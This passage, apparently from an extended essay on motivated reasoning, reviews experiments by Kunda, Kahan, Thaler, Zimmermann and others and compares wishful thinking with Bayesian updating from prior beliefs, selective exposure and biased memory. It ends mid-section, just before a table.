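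Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 participants, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis of attitudes after exclusions. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. In one condition, the experimenter reminded students that they were free to decline and gave them a consent form to sign. In another, the experimenter just told them to start. A third group freely chose to write about something neutral. Students who received the reminder felt freer to refuse than those who did not (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the reminder made no significant difference to their attitudes towards the policy. Students who wrote in favour of the policy had more favourable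 attitudes afterwards than students who wrote the neutral essay.

Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the difference from the neutral essay "tends to support" the core of dissonance theory. But the difference could also have arisen without discomfort. The students had spent up to five minutes thinking of arguments for only one side, which could make anyone a little more sympathetic to it. This would still be a one-sided search, but one caused by the instructions rather than by a wish.

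The failure matters especially for Kunda's argument. She had considered whether an extreme statement acts as an anchor towards which a person's attitude drifts, but thought this was probably not enough by itself, because attitudes did not change when people had no choice about what they said. If choice makes no difference, that reply no longer works. The replication did not retest the experiments in which people blamed their arousal on a pill, but Vaidis and colleagues list the 1974 pill experiment among studies that used this method with about 20 people per condition, so that experiment also needs a larger test.

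### Choosing a rule of inference

Kunda's account applies to rules as well as memories. Her best example is a 1987 experiment by Ginossar and Trope, which used a puzzle by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the puzzle, a cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was green. Solvers must estimate how likely it is that the cab was green.

In the usual version, one company owns 85% of the city's cabs and another owns 15%, and the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the smaller company's cabs are green and the larger company's are blue. Of every 100 cabs, 15 are green, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them green. The other 85 are blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of them green. The witness would therefore say "green" 29 times and be right 12 times, so the probability that the cab was green is 12/29, or about 41%. Most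 people answer 80%, relying on the witness and ignoring the base rate, the share of all cabs that are green.

Ginossar and Trope asked some participants to answer as if they were the green company's lawyer. These participants did use the base rate, and gave much lower estimates when it was low. Kunda takes this as a sign that people look for a rule that gives the answer they want. One might object that these participants were only pretending to have a motive. A person can argue a client's case without coming to believe it, so the experiment is better evidence of which arguments people find than of what they end up thinking.

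Sanitioso and Kunda studied a different rule, that a larger sample gives a better prediction. Participants decided how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' final ranking for the season. Some expected watching to take a lot of effort, and others expected little. Only those who expected a lot of effort said that a set of competitions would predict the ranking better than a single one.

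This seems surprising because people usually emphasize sample size to justify collecting more data. Kunda's explanation depends on how quickly predictions improve. If three competitions are far more informative than one, three may be enough, but if each adds very little, a careful person might have to watch a dozen. People who want to stop early therefore have a reason to believe that predictions improve quickly. This explanation attributes clever reasoning to participants, who may simply have thought harder about a decision that would take up their time.

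In both experiments, the researchers assigned people's goals at random, which is an advantage over many studies in this field. Without random assignment, it is hard to know whether the goal or the way of thinking came first. For example, Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that infrequent gamblers imagine better outcomes after a loss and worse ones after a win, while frequent gamblers imagine both after either result. This may help frequent gamblers keep playing, but years of playing might also have taught them to think that way.

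### Biased search or longer search

Kunda cautioned that the results of the two experiments on rules could be explained in two ways. A wish might make people look only for rules that help them, or it might make them take the problem more seriously, search longer but fairly, and find a better rule that happens to help. Ginossar and Trope's participants who played lawyers may have used the base rate because it favoured their client, or because the role made them think harder. Likewise, Sanitioso and Kunda did not measure how hard the participants who expected an easy task were thinking.

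Kunda proposed two designs that would separate these possibilities. The first keeps the goal the same and changes whether the rule helps. Imagine that all participants play the green company's lawyer, but for half of them 85% of the city's cabs are green. The witness's word and the base rate now point the same way, and the correct answer rises to 96%. A lawyer who wants to clear the company would do better to forget about the base rate. If everyone reasoned perfectly with whichever rule they used, they would give these probabilities that the cab was green:

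| How the lawyer reasons | 15% of cabs are green | 85% of cabs are green |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the base rate | 80% | 80% |
| Searches longer but fairly | 41% | 96% |
| Searches only for helpful rules | 41% | 80% |

The right-hand column is the test of which kind of search occurred. Ginossar and Trope found lower estimates when green cabs are rare, but either kind of search would produce that result. Their design could not show whether the lawyers for whom the base rate was unhelpful had also used it.

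Kunda's second design gives people opposite goals and compares the rules they use. For example, the green company's lawyer might cite the base rate, while the blue company's lawyer cites the witness's good record. If the two arguments were equally sophisticated, a difference in effort could not explain why the lawyers chose different ones.

An experiment by Augustinova and colleagues in 2011 makes the longer search seem a serious possibility. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people who had come to believe that rationality rather than intuition leads to success saw themselves as more rational, made more use of base rates, spent longer on the problems and solved more of them correctly. Their wish to think of themselves as rational was a directional goal, and it improved their reasoning. Nothing suggests that they used base rates because they wanted the answers base rates gave.

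In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how long people search for evidence before reaching a conclusion. The psychologist Dan Gilbert summarises their experiments in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In one experiment, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour. Participants who believed green meant they were healthy waited much longer before accepting the result. In another experiment, participants turned over cards with information about a student, most of it damning, until they felt able to judge his intelligence. They turned over more cards if they liked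 him.

A longer search of this kind can mislead people even if the evidence it turns up is unbiased and they read it fairly, because their wishes can affect when they stop. Suppose a medical test misses a disease in one out of ten people who have it. A sick person who takes the test once has a 10% chance of false reassurance. If she retakes it whenever the first result is bad news, and accepts the second result, her chance rises to 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.10), or 19%. Her only mistake was to seek a second opinion on bad news but not on good news.

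*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* distinguishes two possible reasons why people stop gathering evidence early when the news is good. A person may need less evidence to accept a welcome conclusion, or each piece of welcome evidence may move her further than an unwelcome piece would. Both would lead her to the welcome conclusion sooner, so counting the pieces of evidence she looks at isn't enough to tell them apart. The paper separates them using a mathematical model of how evidence builds up towards a decision.

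The saliva test results can also be explained without assuming that students wished to be healthy. Kunda had noted, about earlier experiments with an invented enzyme deficiency, that college students tend to assume they are healthier than average. A student who expects to be healthy, and who believes that a healthy person's strip turns green, will be puzzled when the strip doesn't change and may reasonably wait longer. If she believes that a healthy person's strip stays the same, she sees what she expected and has no reason to wait.

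## Could ordinary updating from prior beliefs explain the same results?

The student who kept watching the strip of paper may have been surprised rather than hopeful. The same doubt applies to much of the early research on motivated reasoning, as Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 and Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued again in 1980. People may reach flattering conclusions, they said, because those conclusions seem more probable given what they already believe.

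Kunda accepted that this objection could explain many experiments. In the earlier studies of an invented enzyme deficiency, students with a positive test result rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those with a negative result. Students might have done the same simply because they expected to be healthy. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. The smokers may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe, and that belief might even be why they smoked.

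The critics also argued that their explanation was simpler. Everyone accepts that people have expectations and reason from them, so if expectations can explain every result, there is no need to add wishes as a second cause. But by 1990 Kunda thought that only wishes could explain some of the experiments. Once a theory includes wishes, she argued, it is simpler to use them to explain the doubtful cases too than to assume a separate difference in prior beliefs for each one. This is a good reply to a critic who invents prior beliefs after seeing the results. It is less convincing about smokers, who very probably did have different prior beliefs from non-smokers.

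### The death-penalty study

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited supporters and opponents of capital punishment and gave them two studies that used different methods. One study concluded that capital punishment deters crime, and the other that it does not. Participants raised reasonable objections to the methods, such as small samples, non-random selection or missing controls, but they found more fault with whichever study contradicted their views. After reading both studies, the two sides were further apart than before.

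Kunda noted two limits to this result. The researchers gave participants criticisms and counterarguments, so the experiment did not test whether people would think of such objections on their own. Participants on both sides also moved towards the conclusion of a single study after reading it, before they saw any criticisms.

Prior beliefs can easily explain the uneven criticism. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that executions deter crime. She thinks that half of all studies on the question are sound, and that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, while a worthless one gets it 50% of the time. If a study finds that executions deter crime, she should put the chance that it is sound at about 60%. If it finds that they don't, she should put the chance at about 34%. She can reach these estimates without wanting either answer to be true. She treats a surprising result as a sign that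 something went wrong, as a chemist would on reading that water boils at 50°C.

The polarisation is harder to explain. On these assumptions, the two studies are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so they cancel out and the supporter should finish where she began, at 80%. Her doubts about the unwelcome study don't change this, because the calculation already allows for the chance that either study is worthless. If she also rejects it as unsound, she is counting her prior belief twice.

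Polarisation can still be rational if the two sides differ in other beliefs. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, used networks of probabilities to work out when people with opposing priors should both become more confident after seeing the same data. Beliefs about researchers could have this effect. Suppose our supporter thinks criminologists dislike the death penalty and would report deterrence 60% of the time if it were real but only 10% if it were not. A study that finds deterrence then multiplies her odds by six. A study that finds none divides them by only 2.25, because she expects criminologists to often report no deterrence even if it is real. Together the two studies take her from 80% to about 91%. An opponent with the opposite suspicion about criminologists would go from 20% to about 9%.

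It is unclear whether Lord's participants held such beliefs. In a later experiment with written arguments on social and political topics, people again rated arguments according to their existing opinions, but those opinions moved with the direction and quality of the evidence instead of polarising. The uneven criticism in the 1979 study therefore looks more robust than the polarisation, and it is also easier to explain without a motive.

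### The caffeine study

Kunda designed her 1987 caffeine experiment to address this objection. If women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article because of a general faith in caffeine, men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too, since they presumably hold much the same beliefs about caffeine. The women should also have doubted the article when it described the risk as mild. Neither happened, so the sceptics were the people who had something serious to lose if the article was right.

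This removes the simplest version of the objection, but a more elaborate version survives because nobody had randomly assigned the women to drink a lot of coffee. A woman who has drunk six cups a day for fifteen years without falling seriously ill has some evidence against the article, whereas a man's good health is not evidence about a danger to women. Her experience is also stronger evidence against a serious disease than against a mild one, which she might have without noticing. Kunda claimed only that her study made "a stronger case" for motivation than the earlier ones.

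Her 1989 follow-up with B. R. Sherman also varied the conclusion. Participants read a detailed account of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed the progress of a serious disease. Heavy consumers were less persuaded when caffeine sped up the disease, and light consumers were less persuaded when it slowed the disease, so heavy consumers were not simply harder to convince of anything. Participants who disliked the study's conclusion listed fewer methodological strengths when asked for them. They still rated its strong features above its weak ones, so they had evidently read it with some care. But heavy coffee drinkers may expect coffee to be good for them, and people who avoid it may expect the reverse, so prior beliefs could produce this pattern too.

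Kunda had a better answer in experiments that randomly assigned people's motives. In her trivia experiment with Klein, some players learned that the man with the perfect score would be their partner, and others that he would be their opponent. His role gave them no information about how much history he knew. Prior beliefs can't explain why the two groups judged him differently, because random assignment should have made those beliefs equal on average.

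### Why final beliefs cannot settle the matter

Clara's wish and Ben's reassuring studies led them to the same probability. However much a wish shifts someone's odds, a Bayesian without the wish could reach the same answer from a different prior. For example, a reader with no initial view on a proposition starts at odds of 1 to 1. She sees evidence that is three times as likely if the proposition is true as if it is false, and her wish for it to be true doubles her odds. She ends at 1 × 3 × 2, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A reader with no wish who started at 2 to 1 would also reach 6 to 1 on the same evidence.

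Asking people for their priors before showing them the evidence would let us tell the two readers above apart. But knowing their priors isn't enough in general, as Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* We also need to know how strong the evidence ought to look to each reader. The table adds a second, independent report of the same strength and two more readers.

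| Reader | Prior odds | Strength of each report | Effect of the wish | Odds after one report | Odds after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish acts once | 1:1 | 3:1 | doubles the odds once | 6:1 | 18:1 |
| Bayesian with a higher prior | 2:1 | 3:1 | none | 6:1 | 18:1 |
| Wish acts on every report | 1:1 | 3:1 | doubles the odds each time | 6:1 | 36:1 |
| Bayesian who trusts the source more | 1:1 | 6:1 | none | 6:1 | 36:1 |

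The last two readers have the same prior and the same odds at every stage. They differ only in that one finds the reports convincing because she likes them, and the other because she thinks well of whoever wrote them.

Correcting for measured priors can also make motivated reasoning look weaker than it is. The reader who starts at 2 to 1 may have reached those odds through earlier wishful thinking. An experimenter who corrects for her prior would then remove part of the effect they were looking for and conclude that the reader reasons without bias.

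Andrew Little treated this problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). His survey of solutions with Nunnari begins with experiments that use artificial evidence of known strength, so there is a correct amount for people to change their minds. They think such experiments give a clear test but are less realistic, since news rarely comes with a stated probability of being true. Another solution is to change the motive while keeping the evidence the same, which they do by varying the order in which people learn things.

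### Good news, bad news and no news

Most experiments with artificial evidence concern flattering beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test, and then gets a message about her result that she knows is right 75% of the time. Good news should raise her estimate to 75%, and bad news should lower it to 25%. If good news raises it to 70% and bad news lowers it only to 40%, she has moved twice as far in response to good news, and her prior can't explain the difference.

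Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) found this kind of asymmetry, but Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* lists five other papers from 2011 to 2020 that did not. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, describes the record as mixed, with some experiments finding stronger responses to bad news. The setting seems to matter. Drobner (2022) found that people updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but gave good and bad news equal weight when they did. Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking about possible losses but not about possible gains.

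Thaler suspects that many of these experiments were not sensitive enough. People in them change their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires after any message, good or bad, which can hide a small bias in one direction. Thaler therefore sent messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing.

About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions online. One question gave the 2008 US rate of murder and manslaughter, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the 2016 rate. Participants guessed a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying either that the true answer was above their guess or that it was below. The message came from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one.

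If a Republican guesses 60, she is saying that the answer is as likely to be above 60 as below it. If she then reads that the answer is higher, she should think that a truthful source and a lying one each had a 50% chance of sending that message, so it should not change her trust in the source. This is true whatever her prior beliefs about crime, because her guess already takes them into account. It would also be true if she gave all evidence too little weight, because the message gives her no evidence about whether the source is truthful.

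On nine politicised topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant on eight topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Participants also put too much trust in good news about their own performance. A second experiment with new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

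The bias is real but modest. If trust in the two kinds of message were equally far above and below 50%, a 9-point gap would mean that a party motive multiplies the odds by about 1.2, much less than the doubling in the example above. Participants' initial errors tended to favour their own side, so the messages that suited them were often false. As a result, they trusted the lying source's messages more than the truthful source's on politicised topics, but not on neutral ones.

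The design depends on honest guesses. If our Republican really thought 65 was the midpoint but said 60 to seem moderate, she would be right to believe a message saying the answer was higher. Thaler checked whether people with lopsided beliefs who misreported their midpoints explained the results, and found that they did not. Participants also had a financial reason to be careful, since accurate guesses and accurate judgements of the source both raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

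Thaler then used the method to find out which questions provoke motivated reasoning, and concluded in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that good news alone is not enough. This fits the mixed evidence on good and bad news, and it counts against the view that every preference biases belief.

### Partisans and numbers

Critics have pressed the prior-belief objection hardest in politics. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they want to be true, but they also differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, and experimenters cannot assign people to a party at random. In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that studies of partisan reasoning had not separated the effects of these differences. James Druckman and Mary McGrath had made a similar case about climate change in 2019. A person who sincerely wants the truth, but thinks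 climate scientists are unreliable, will dismiss their reports much as a motivated reasoner would. Druckman and McGrath concluded that there was little clear evidence that motivated reasoning was either common or rare. They added that the difference matters for persuasion, because someone who distrusts climate scientists may need a messenger they trust more than they need reassurance.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, thought researchers could distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary updating by looking at the term in Bayes' rule for the strength of new evidence. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* contrasts three ways people might judge that strength. A good Bayesian uses criteria that lead towards the truth, a person with confirmation bias judges the evidence by their existing beliefs about the facts, and a politically motivated reasoner judges it by their political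 outlook. An experimenter should therefore test whether people weigh the same evidence differently when its political meaning changes.

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from a 2013 study with Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic. Participants had to work out what a small table of results showed. Some saw a table about a skin cream, and others saw one about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. If crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one, a hasty reader might compare 200 with 80 and conclude that the ban works, even though crime fell in a smaller proportion of the cities with a ban (67%) than of those without one (80%). Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers were more partisan about the handgun table than people who were not. They tended to use their skill to see through a misleading impression when the correct answer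 suited their politics. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy".

Kahan concluded that politically motivated reasoning reflects too much rationality rather than too little, because a voter gains nothing from being right about gun policy and may lose friends by disagreeing with them. *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a sympathetic commentary, objects that being rational only when it helps your side is still too little rationality.

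Prior beliefs could also explain these results without any motive. Checking proportions takes effort, and it makes sense to check a result more carefully when it looks wrong. If a skilled reader expects gun bans to fail and the table seems to show that they work, she will be suspicious, do the division and find the error. If the table seems to show that they fail, she will see no reason to check. Less skilled readers can't find the error however suspicious they are, so the parties will differ more among skilled readers. This weakens Kahan's test, because a person's prior belief can affect the weight she gives to evidence even if she has no loyalty to a party.

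The finding has not held up well. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* describes a replication attempt that found motivated reasoning in general, but no more of it among more numerate people. In other studies using similar problems, more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's final political beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. More analytic people ended up closer to the Bayesian's beliefs, and there was little sign that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

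Answers in such studies also may not reflect what respondents believe. Kahan deliberately did not pay for correct answers, because ordinary citizens have no such stake when they read the news. But experiments on factual learning have found that some unpaid respondents give an answer that suits their side even when they know the correct one. Paying respondents to report facts faithfully made their answers more honest, but it also made them more biased in judging whether the evidence was credible.

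Defenders of the older research have replied in two ways. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) argues that studies in which people judge the same evidence more favorably when it suits their party do demonstrate bias, and that laypeople agree. This is reasonable if bias means applying a double standard. A referee who calls more fouls on the visiting team is biased even if he sincerely expects visitors to foul more. But the argument does not show that a wish produced the double standard, which is what the critics dispute.

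The other reply is to design better experiments. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told some people a fact relevant to a political issue and asked their opinion on the issue. They asked others what they would think if the same fact were true. People have less reason to resist a fact that may not be real. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, opinions moved less in response to the real fact, especially when it was unwelcome. But people told the fact was real could still doubt it, while the others were asked to assume it was true. If people find unwelcome facts less plausible to begin with, ordinary doubt would produce the same pattern.

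### Changing the motive

The remaining option is to change what people want while holding everything else constant. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that most scholars now agree this is necessary, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly in politics.

Little and Nunnari tried to distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary updating by changing the order of information. A Bayesian who receives the same evidence in a different order should end with the same belief, just as multiplying by three and then by two gives the same result as multiplying by two and then by three. A motivated reasoner might end with a different belief. She may dismiss arguments against a policy if she already knows that her party supports it, but if she learns this only after reading the arguments, it is too late for her loyalty to affect how she reads them.

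In their first study, Americans read about real ballot propositions, with reasons for or against them and examples of politicians who supported or opposed them. The researchers varied the politicians' party and whether participants learned it before or after reading the reasons. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But the endorsement had no greater effect when it came first, and participants were no better at remembering reasons that suited their party. They seem to have used the endorsement as information, as they might use a recommendation from a friend with similar tastes. Someone who looked only at the size of the party effect could easily have taken it for motivated reasoning.

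The second study left out political parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Prior beliefs cannot explain the increase, since chance determined both the side and the order. About half of the effect came from beliefs shifting towards the assigned side while people read. The paper suggests that activists and politicians, who spend their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

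But a person who has to make a case doesn't need to want it to be true. She may just notice the points she can use, like the student who asks herself a one-sided question. Qiao's experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a wish alone. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and had to judge which urn it came from. They didn't know which of two sets of urns the computer was using, so the ball's colour had two possible explanations. In some rounds they earned the same amount whichever urn it was, and in others they earned more if it was Urn X. The extra money raised their stated probability of Urn X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most of the effect came from the roughly 17% of participants who tended to settle on whichever explanation fitted best and ignore the other. Their estimates rose by 8.4 points, compared with 0.5 for participants who weighed both explanations.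 A small preference can have a large effect on someone who relies on one explanation at a time, because it may be enough to make them switch explanations.

Prior beliefs are also unlikely to explain the result of Kunda's trivia experiment, because participants were randomly assigned, though one-sided questioning might explain it. The party gap in Thaler's experiments is harder still to explain without a motive, because participants' prior beliefs gave them no basis for judging the messages. The caffeine study suggests motivated reasoning, but personal experience might account for its result. What people already believed can explain the results on enzyme tests, smokers' doubts, the death penalty, motivated numeracy and party endorsements. Wishes may have contributed to any of these results, but the results would look much the same without them. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less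 so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier research does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

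## How does selection change what an agent knows over time?

Most of the biases in these experiments are small, and a small bias in one judgement may do little harm, but people base later reasoning on what they have already read, remembered and concluded. A directional goal can leave gaps in a person's knowledge by influencing what she looks up, stores and later recalls. It can also lead her to form new beliefs that support the conclusion she wants, and these may be false.

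### What people look up

Psychologists call the preference for agreeable information selective exposure. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support that opinion or decision. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 300 groups of participants and found that, on average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this into about 1.92 supporting items chosen for each opposing one.

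The size of the preference depended heavily on the circumstances. A negative number below means that people preferred opposing information.

| Circumstances | Preference for agreeable information (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Issue tied to participants' values | 0.51 |
| Issue not tied to their values | 0.24 |
| Low confidence in their own view | 0.45 |
| High confidence in their own view | 0.23 |
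| Agreeable information more useful for a task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information more useful for a task | −0.39 |

Opposing information was more useful for only 11 of the 300 groups, such as people preparing for a debate, so there is fairly little evidence for the reversal.

The people most confident in their beliefs skipped opposing articles the least. Hart and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed people avoid arguments they doubt they can answer. Prior beliefs could explain some selective exposure, since it makes sense to skip an article you expect to be wrong, but if that were the main reason, the most confident people would have skipped the most.

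Participants did not read more evenly when the issue affected their own lives, although the researchers had also expected this. The preference was 0.39 when participants had something at stake and 0.35 when they didn't, and a second method of analysis gave a larger gap in the same direction. This fits Kunda's suspicion that higher stakes need not reduce bias, though the issues probably differed in other ways too.

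A person's surroundings can also select what they learn. A 1965 review by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears found that in everyday life people mostly encounter information they agree with because more of it is around them. Someone whose friends all vote the same way may hear only one side's arguments without ever avoiding the other's.

Deliberate avoidance goes further, because the person knows the information exists and chooses not to have it. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, cites two studies of medical information, one of them on testing for Huntington disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. They suggest that people may avoid a result that threatens a comforting belief. Avoidance need not produce a false belief, since a woman who declines the test can admit that she doesn't know whether she carries the gene. But she makes a mistake if she begins to treat the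 lack of a bad result as evidence that she doesn't carry it.

### What people store and recall

Zimmermann's own experiment concerned information people had already received. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, took a short intelligence test and estimated the chance that they ranked in the top half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen members of the group, so two participants with the same rank could get different news. Two or three wins counted as good news, and one or none as bad.

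Some students gave a new estimate that day and others a month later. Another group learned, shortly after getting the news, that they would have to judge their rank accurately a month later. The table gives the average change in their estimates, in percentage points.

| When students gave the new estimate | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | up 11 | down 14 |
| A month later, without warning | up 11 | down 4 |
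| A month later, with warning | up 13 | down 16 |

The students took the bad news seriously at first, but a month later most of its effect was gone. A test of how much they changed their beliefs the day they got the news would not have shown this decline.

Another group was asked to recall how many of the three comparisons they had won. Twenty minutes after the feedback, all but one answered correctly. After a month, when a correct answer earned €2, 91% of those who had received good news were right, but only 50% of those who had received bad news were. Those who had received bad news tended to remember more wins than they had achieved. They also remembered less than the others about the parts of the session that involved the intelligence test, but about as much about the rest.

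When Zimmermann raised the payment to €50, without telling students in advance, accuracy after bad news rose to 77%. This suggests that much of the memory was still there and that students had been avoiding it. Some may have guessed, since at €2 a quarter of those with bad news had answered "I don't recall", which paid nothing. But even if all of them had guessed and half had been right, guessing would explain only about 12 points of the 27-point rise. A more serious weakness is that the €50 sessions took place more than a year and a half after the €2 sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

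The two incentives probably worked at different stages. A student who expects to need the information has a reason to rehearse it or write it down. A surprise payment comes too late for that and can only make her try harder to recall what she has already learned. If this is right, the information a person can reason from depends partly on how much remembering it is worth to her.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, looked for the same pattern among 239 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. The managers competed for a bonus every quarter and received a table showing everyone's rank. About two months after one set of results, the researchers offered them $1.50 for recalling their rank to within ten places. The best performers were quite accurate, but managers below the very top made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour.

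The managers also predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in next. Compared with a statistical forecast from their past results, 48% were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Those who remembered their past rank too favourably were especially likely to be too optimistic about the next one. A manager may expect to do well because she misremembers her past rank, or she may already be confident and fill in a forgotten rank with a flattering guess. The study can't rule out the second explanation, because it didn't randomly vary managers' memories or confidence.

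Similarly, Fernbach and Walters (2021) recruited about 900 investors and found that they remembered their past investments as better than they were. The researchers think this memory bias makes investors overconfident about future returns. Conlon notes that people with biased expectations about their self-control also tend to be biased about the past in the same way.

### How protecting one belief changes others

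Beliefs support and undermine one another, so a person can rarely protect one without adjusting others. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a leader is honest and an 80% chance that a newspaper is reliable. A reliable newspaper accuses every corrupt leader and no honest one. An unreliable newspaper accuses half of all leaders, regardless of whether they are corrupt. The newspaper now accuses this leader of corruption.

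An impartial reader should lower both probabilities, to 31% for the leader's honesty and 62% for the newspaper's reliability. A loyal reader who insists that the leader is honest must conclude that the newspaper is unreliable, because a reliable newspaper would not have accused an honest man.

The following week, the newspaper reports that a local bridge is unsafe. Both readers had thought this 50% likely. If the newspaper's other reports are as reliable as its political ones, the impartial reader should now be 81% sure that the bridge is unsafe. The loyal reader stays at 50%. He may drive across the bridge because of what he wanted to believe about the leader, even though he has no wish to believe anything about the bridge itself.

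Andrew Little's model describes this process more generally. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, assumes that a person settles on the overall view that gives the highest total of two things: how plausible the view is given the evidence (the logarithm of its probability), and how much she likes holding it. She cares directly about only some beliefs, which Little calls core. The rest are auxiliary, and she wants them only to be plausible alongside the core ones. When uncertainty about both follows the usual bell curve, the distortions are:

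distortion of the core belief = strength of the wish × variance of the core belief

distortion of the auxiliary belief = strength of the wish × covariance of the two beliefs

The variance measures how uncertain an impartial person would still be about the core belief after seeing the evidence. The covariance measures how closely the evidence ties the two beliefs together. People should therefore distort a belief more when they know less about its subject, and the distortion should spread most to the beliefs closely connected with it.

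Suppose a newspaper's account of a leader's performance is three points worse than a reader expected, and the reader was equally unsure beforehand about the leader's performance, the newspaper's bias and chance errors in the story. If he is impartial, he will attribute one point to each. If he refuses to think any less of the leader, he has to divide the three points between bias and chance, most plausibly one and a half each. If he can also rule out chance, he has to attribute all three to bias.

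Little's model also implies that a strong partisan may trust inaccurate news sources more than accurate ones, because accurate sources more often report things he can't accept.

The impartial reader's trust in the newspaper fell too, so losing trust in a newspaper after an unwelcome story is not proof of motivated reasoning. Qiao reviews recent experiments that provide better evidence. In 2024 Coutts, Gerhards and Murad gave people feedback that depended on both their own performance and a teammate's. Participants distorted their beliefs about both in ways that protected their view of their own ability. In a 2026 experiment by Avtar and Ballyk, participants judged which of two sources had sent a message about them. They leaned towards whichever answer flattered them, especially when knowing the source would tell them more about themselves.

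The two distortions do not always occur together. Bolte and Fan found in 2024 that people were more inclined to treat flattering reports as independent evidence than otherwise identical unflattering ones, yet their beliefs about their own test scores showed no significant bias. The evidence is also mixed on whether uncertainty increases bias, as Little's model implies it does. One 2024 study found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, but a 2025 study by Hu and Papadokonstantaki found the strongest bias when people knew exactly how accurate their feedback was, and none when its accuracy was ambiguous.

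### Does more evidence repair the damage?

How selection changes what a person knows depends partly on how much they forget. Suppose a claim is true but unwelcome, and each independent report about it is right 70% of the time. Of every 100 reports, about 70 will be unwelcome and 30 welcome. A woman remembers all the welcome reports, forgets some of the unwelcome ones, and takes whatever she remembers at face value.

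If she forgets half of the unwelcome reports, she remembers 35 of them and 30 welcome ones. She will learn more slowly than she should, but with enough reports she will reach the truth. If she forgets 60% of the unwelcome reports, she remembers 28 of them and 30 welcome ones, and further reports will make her increasingly certain of something false. The threshold is four-sevenths, or about 57%, and it rises when the evidence is clearer. If each report were right 90% of the time, she could forget almost 89% of the unwelcome ones and still reach the truth.

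She can do better if she knows that she forgets 60% of unwelcome reports. If the welcome answer were true, she would expect to remember about 12 unwelcome reports and 70 welcome ones. She actually remembers 28 and 30, so she can work out that the unwelcome answer is correct. Zimmermann describes a 2002 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole that allows for people who make this correction fully, partly or not at all. With enough evidence, a person who corrects fully can reach the right answer however much she forgets, unless she forgets every unwelcome report.

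It also matters whether an agent keeps her evidence or only her conclusions. Little's model covers a single judgement, but we can apply the same formula again each time a report arrives. Suppose her initial estimate and the reports are correct on average, and the variance of her initial belief, the variance of each report and the strength of her wish all equal 1. The table shows how far her estimate will be from the truth on average.

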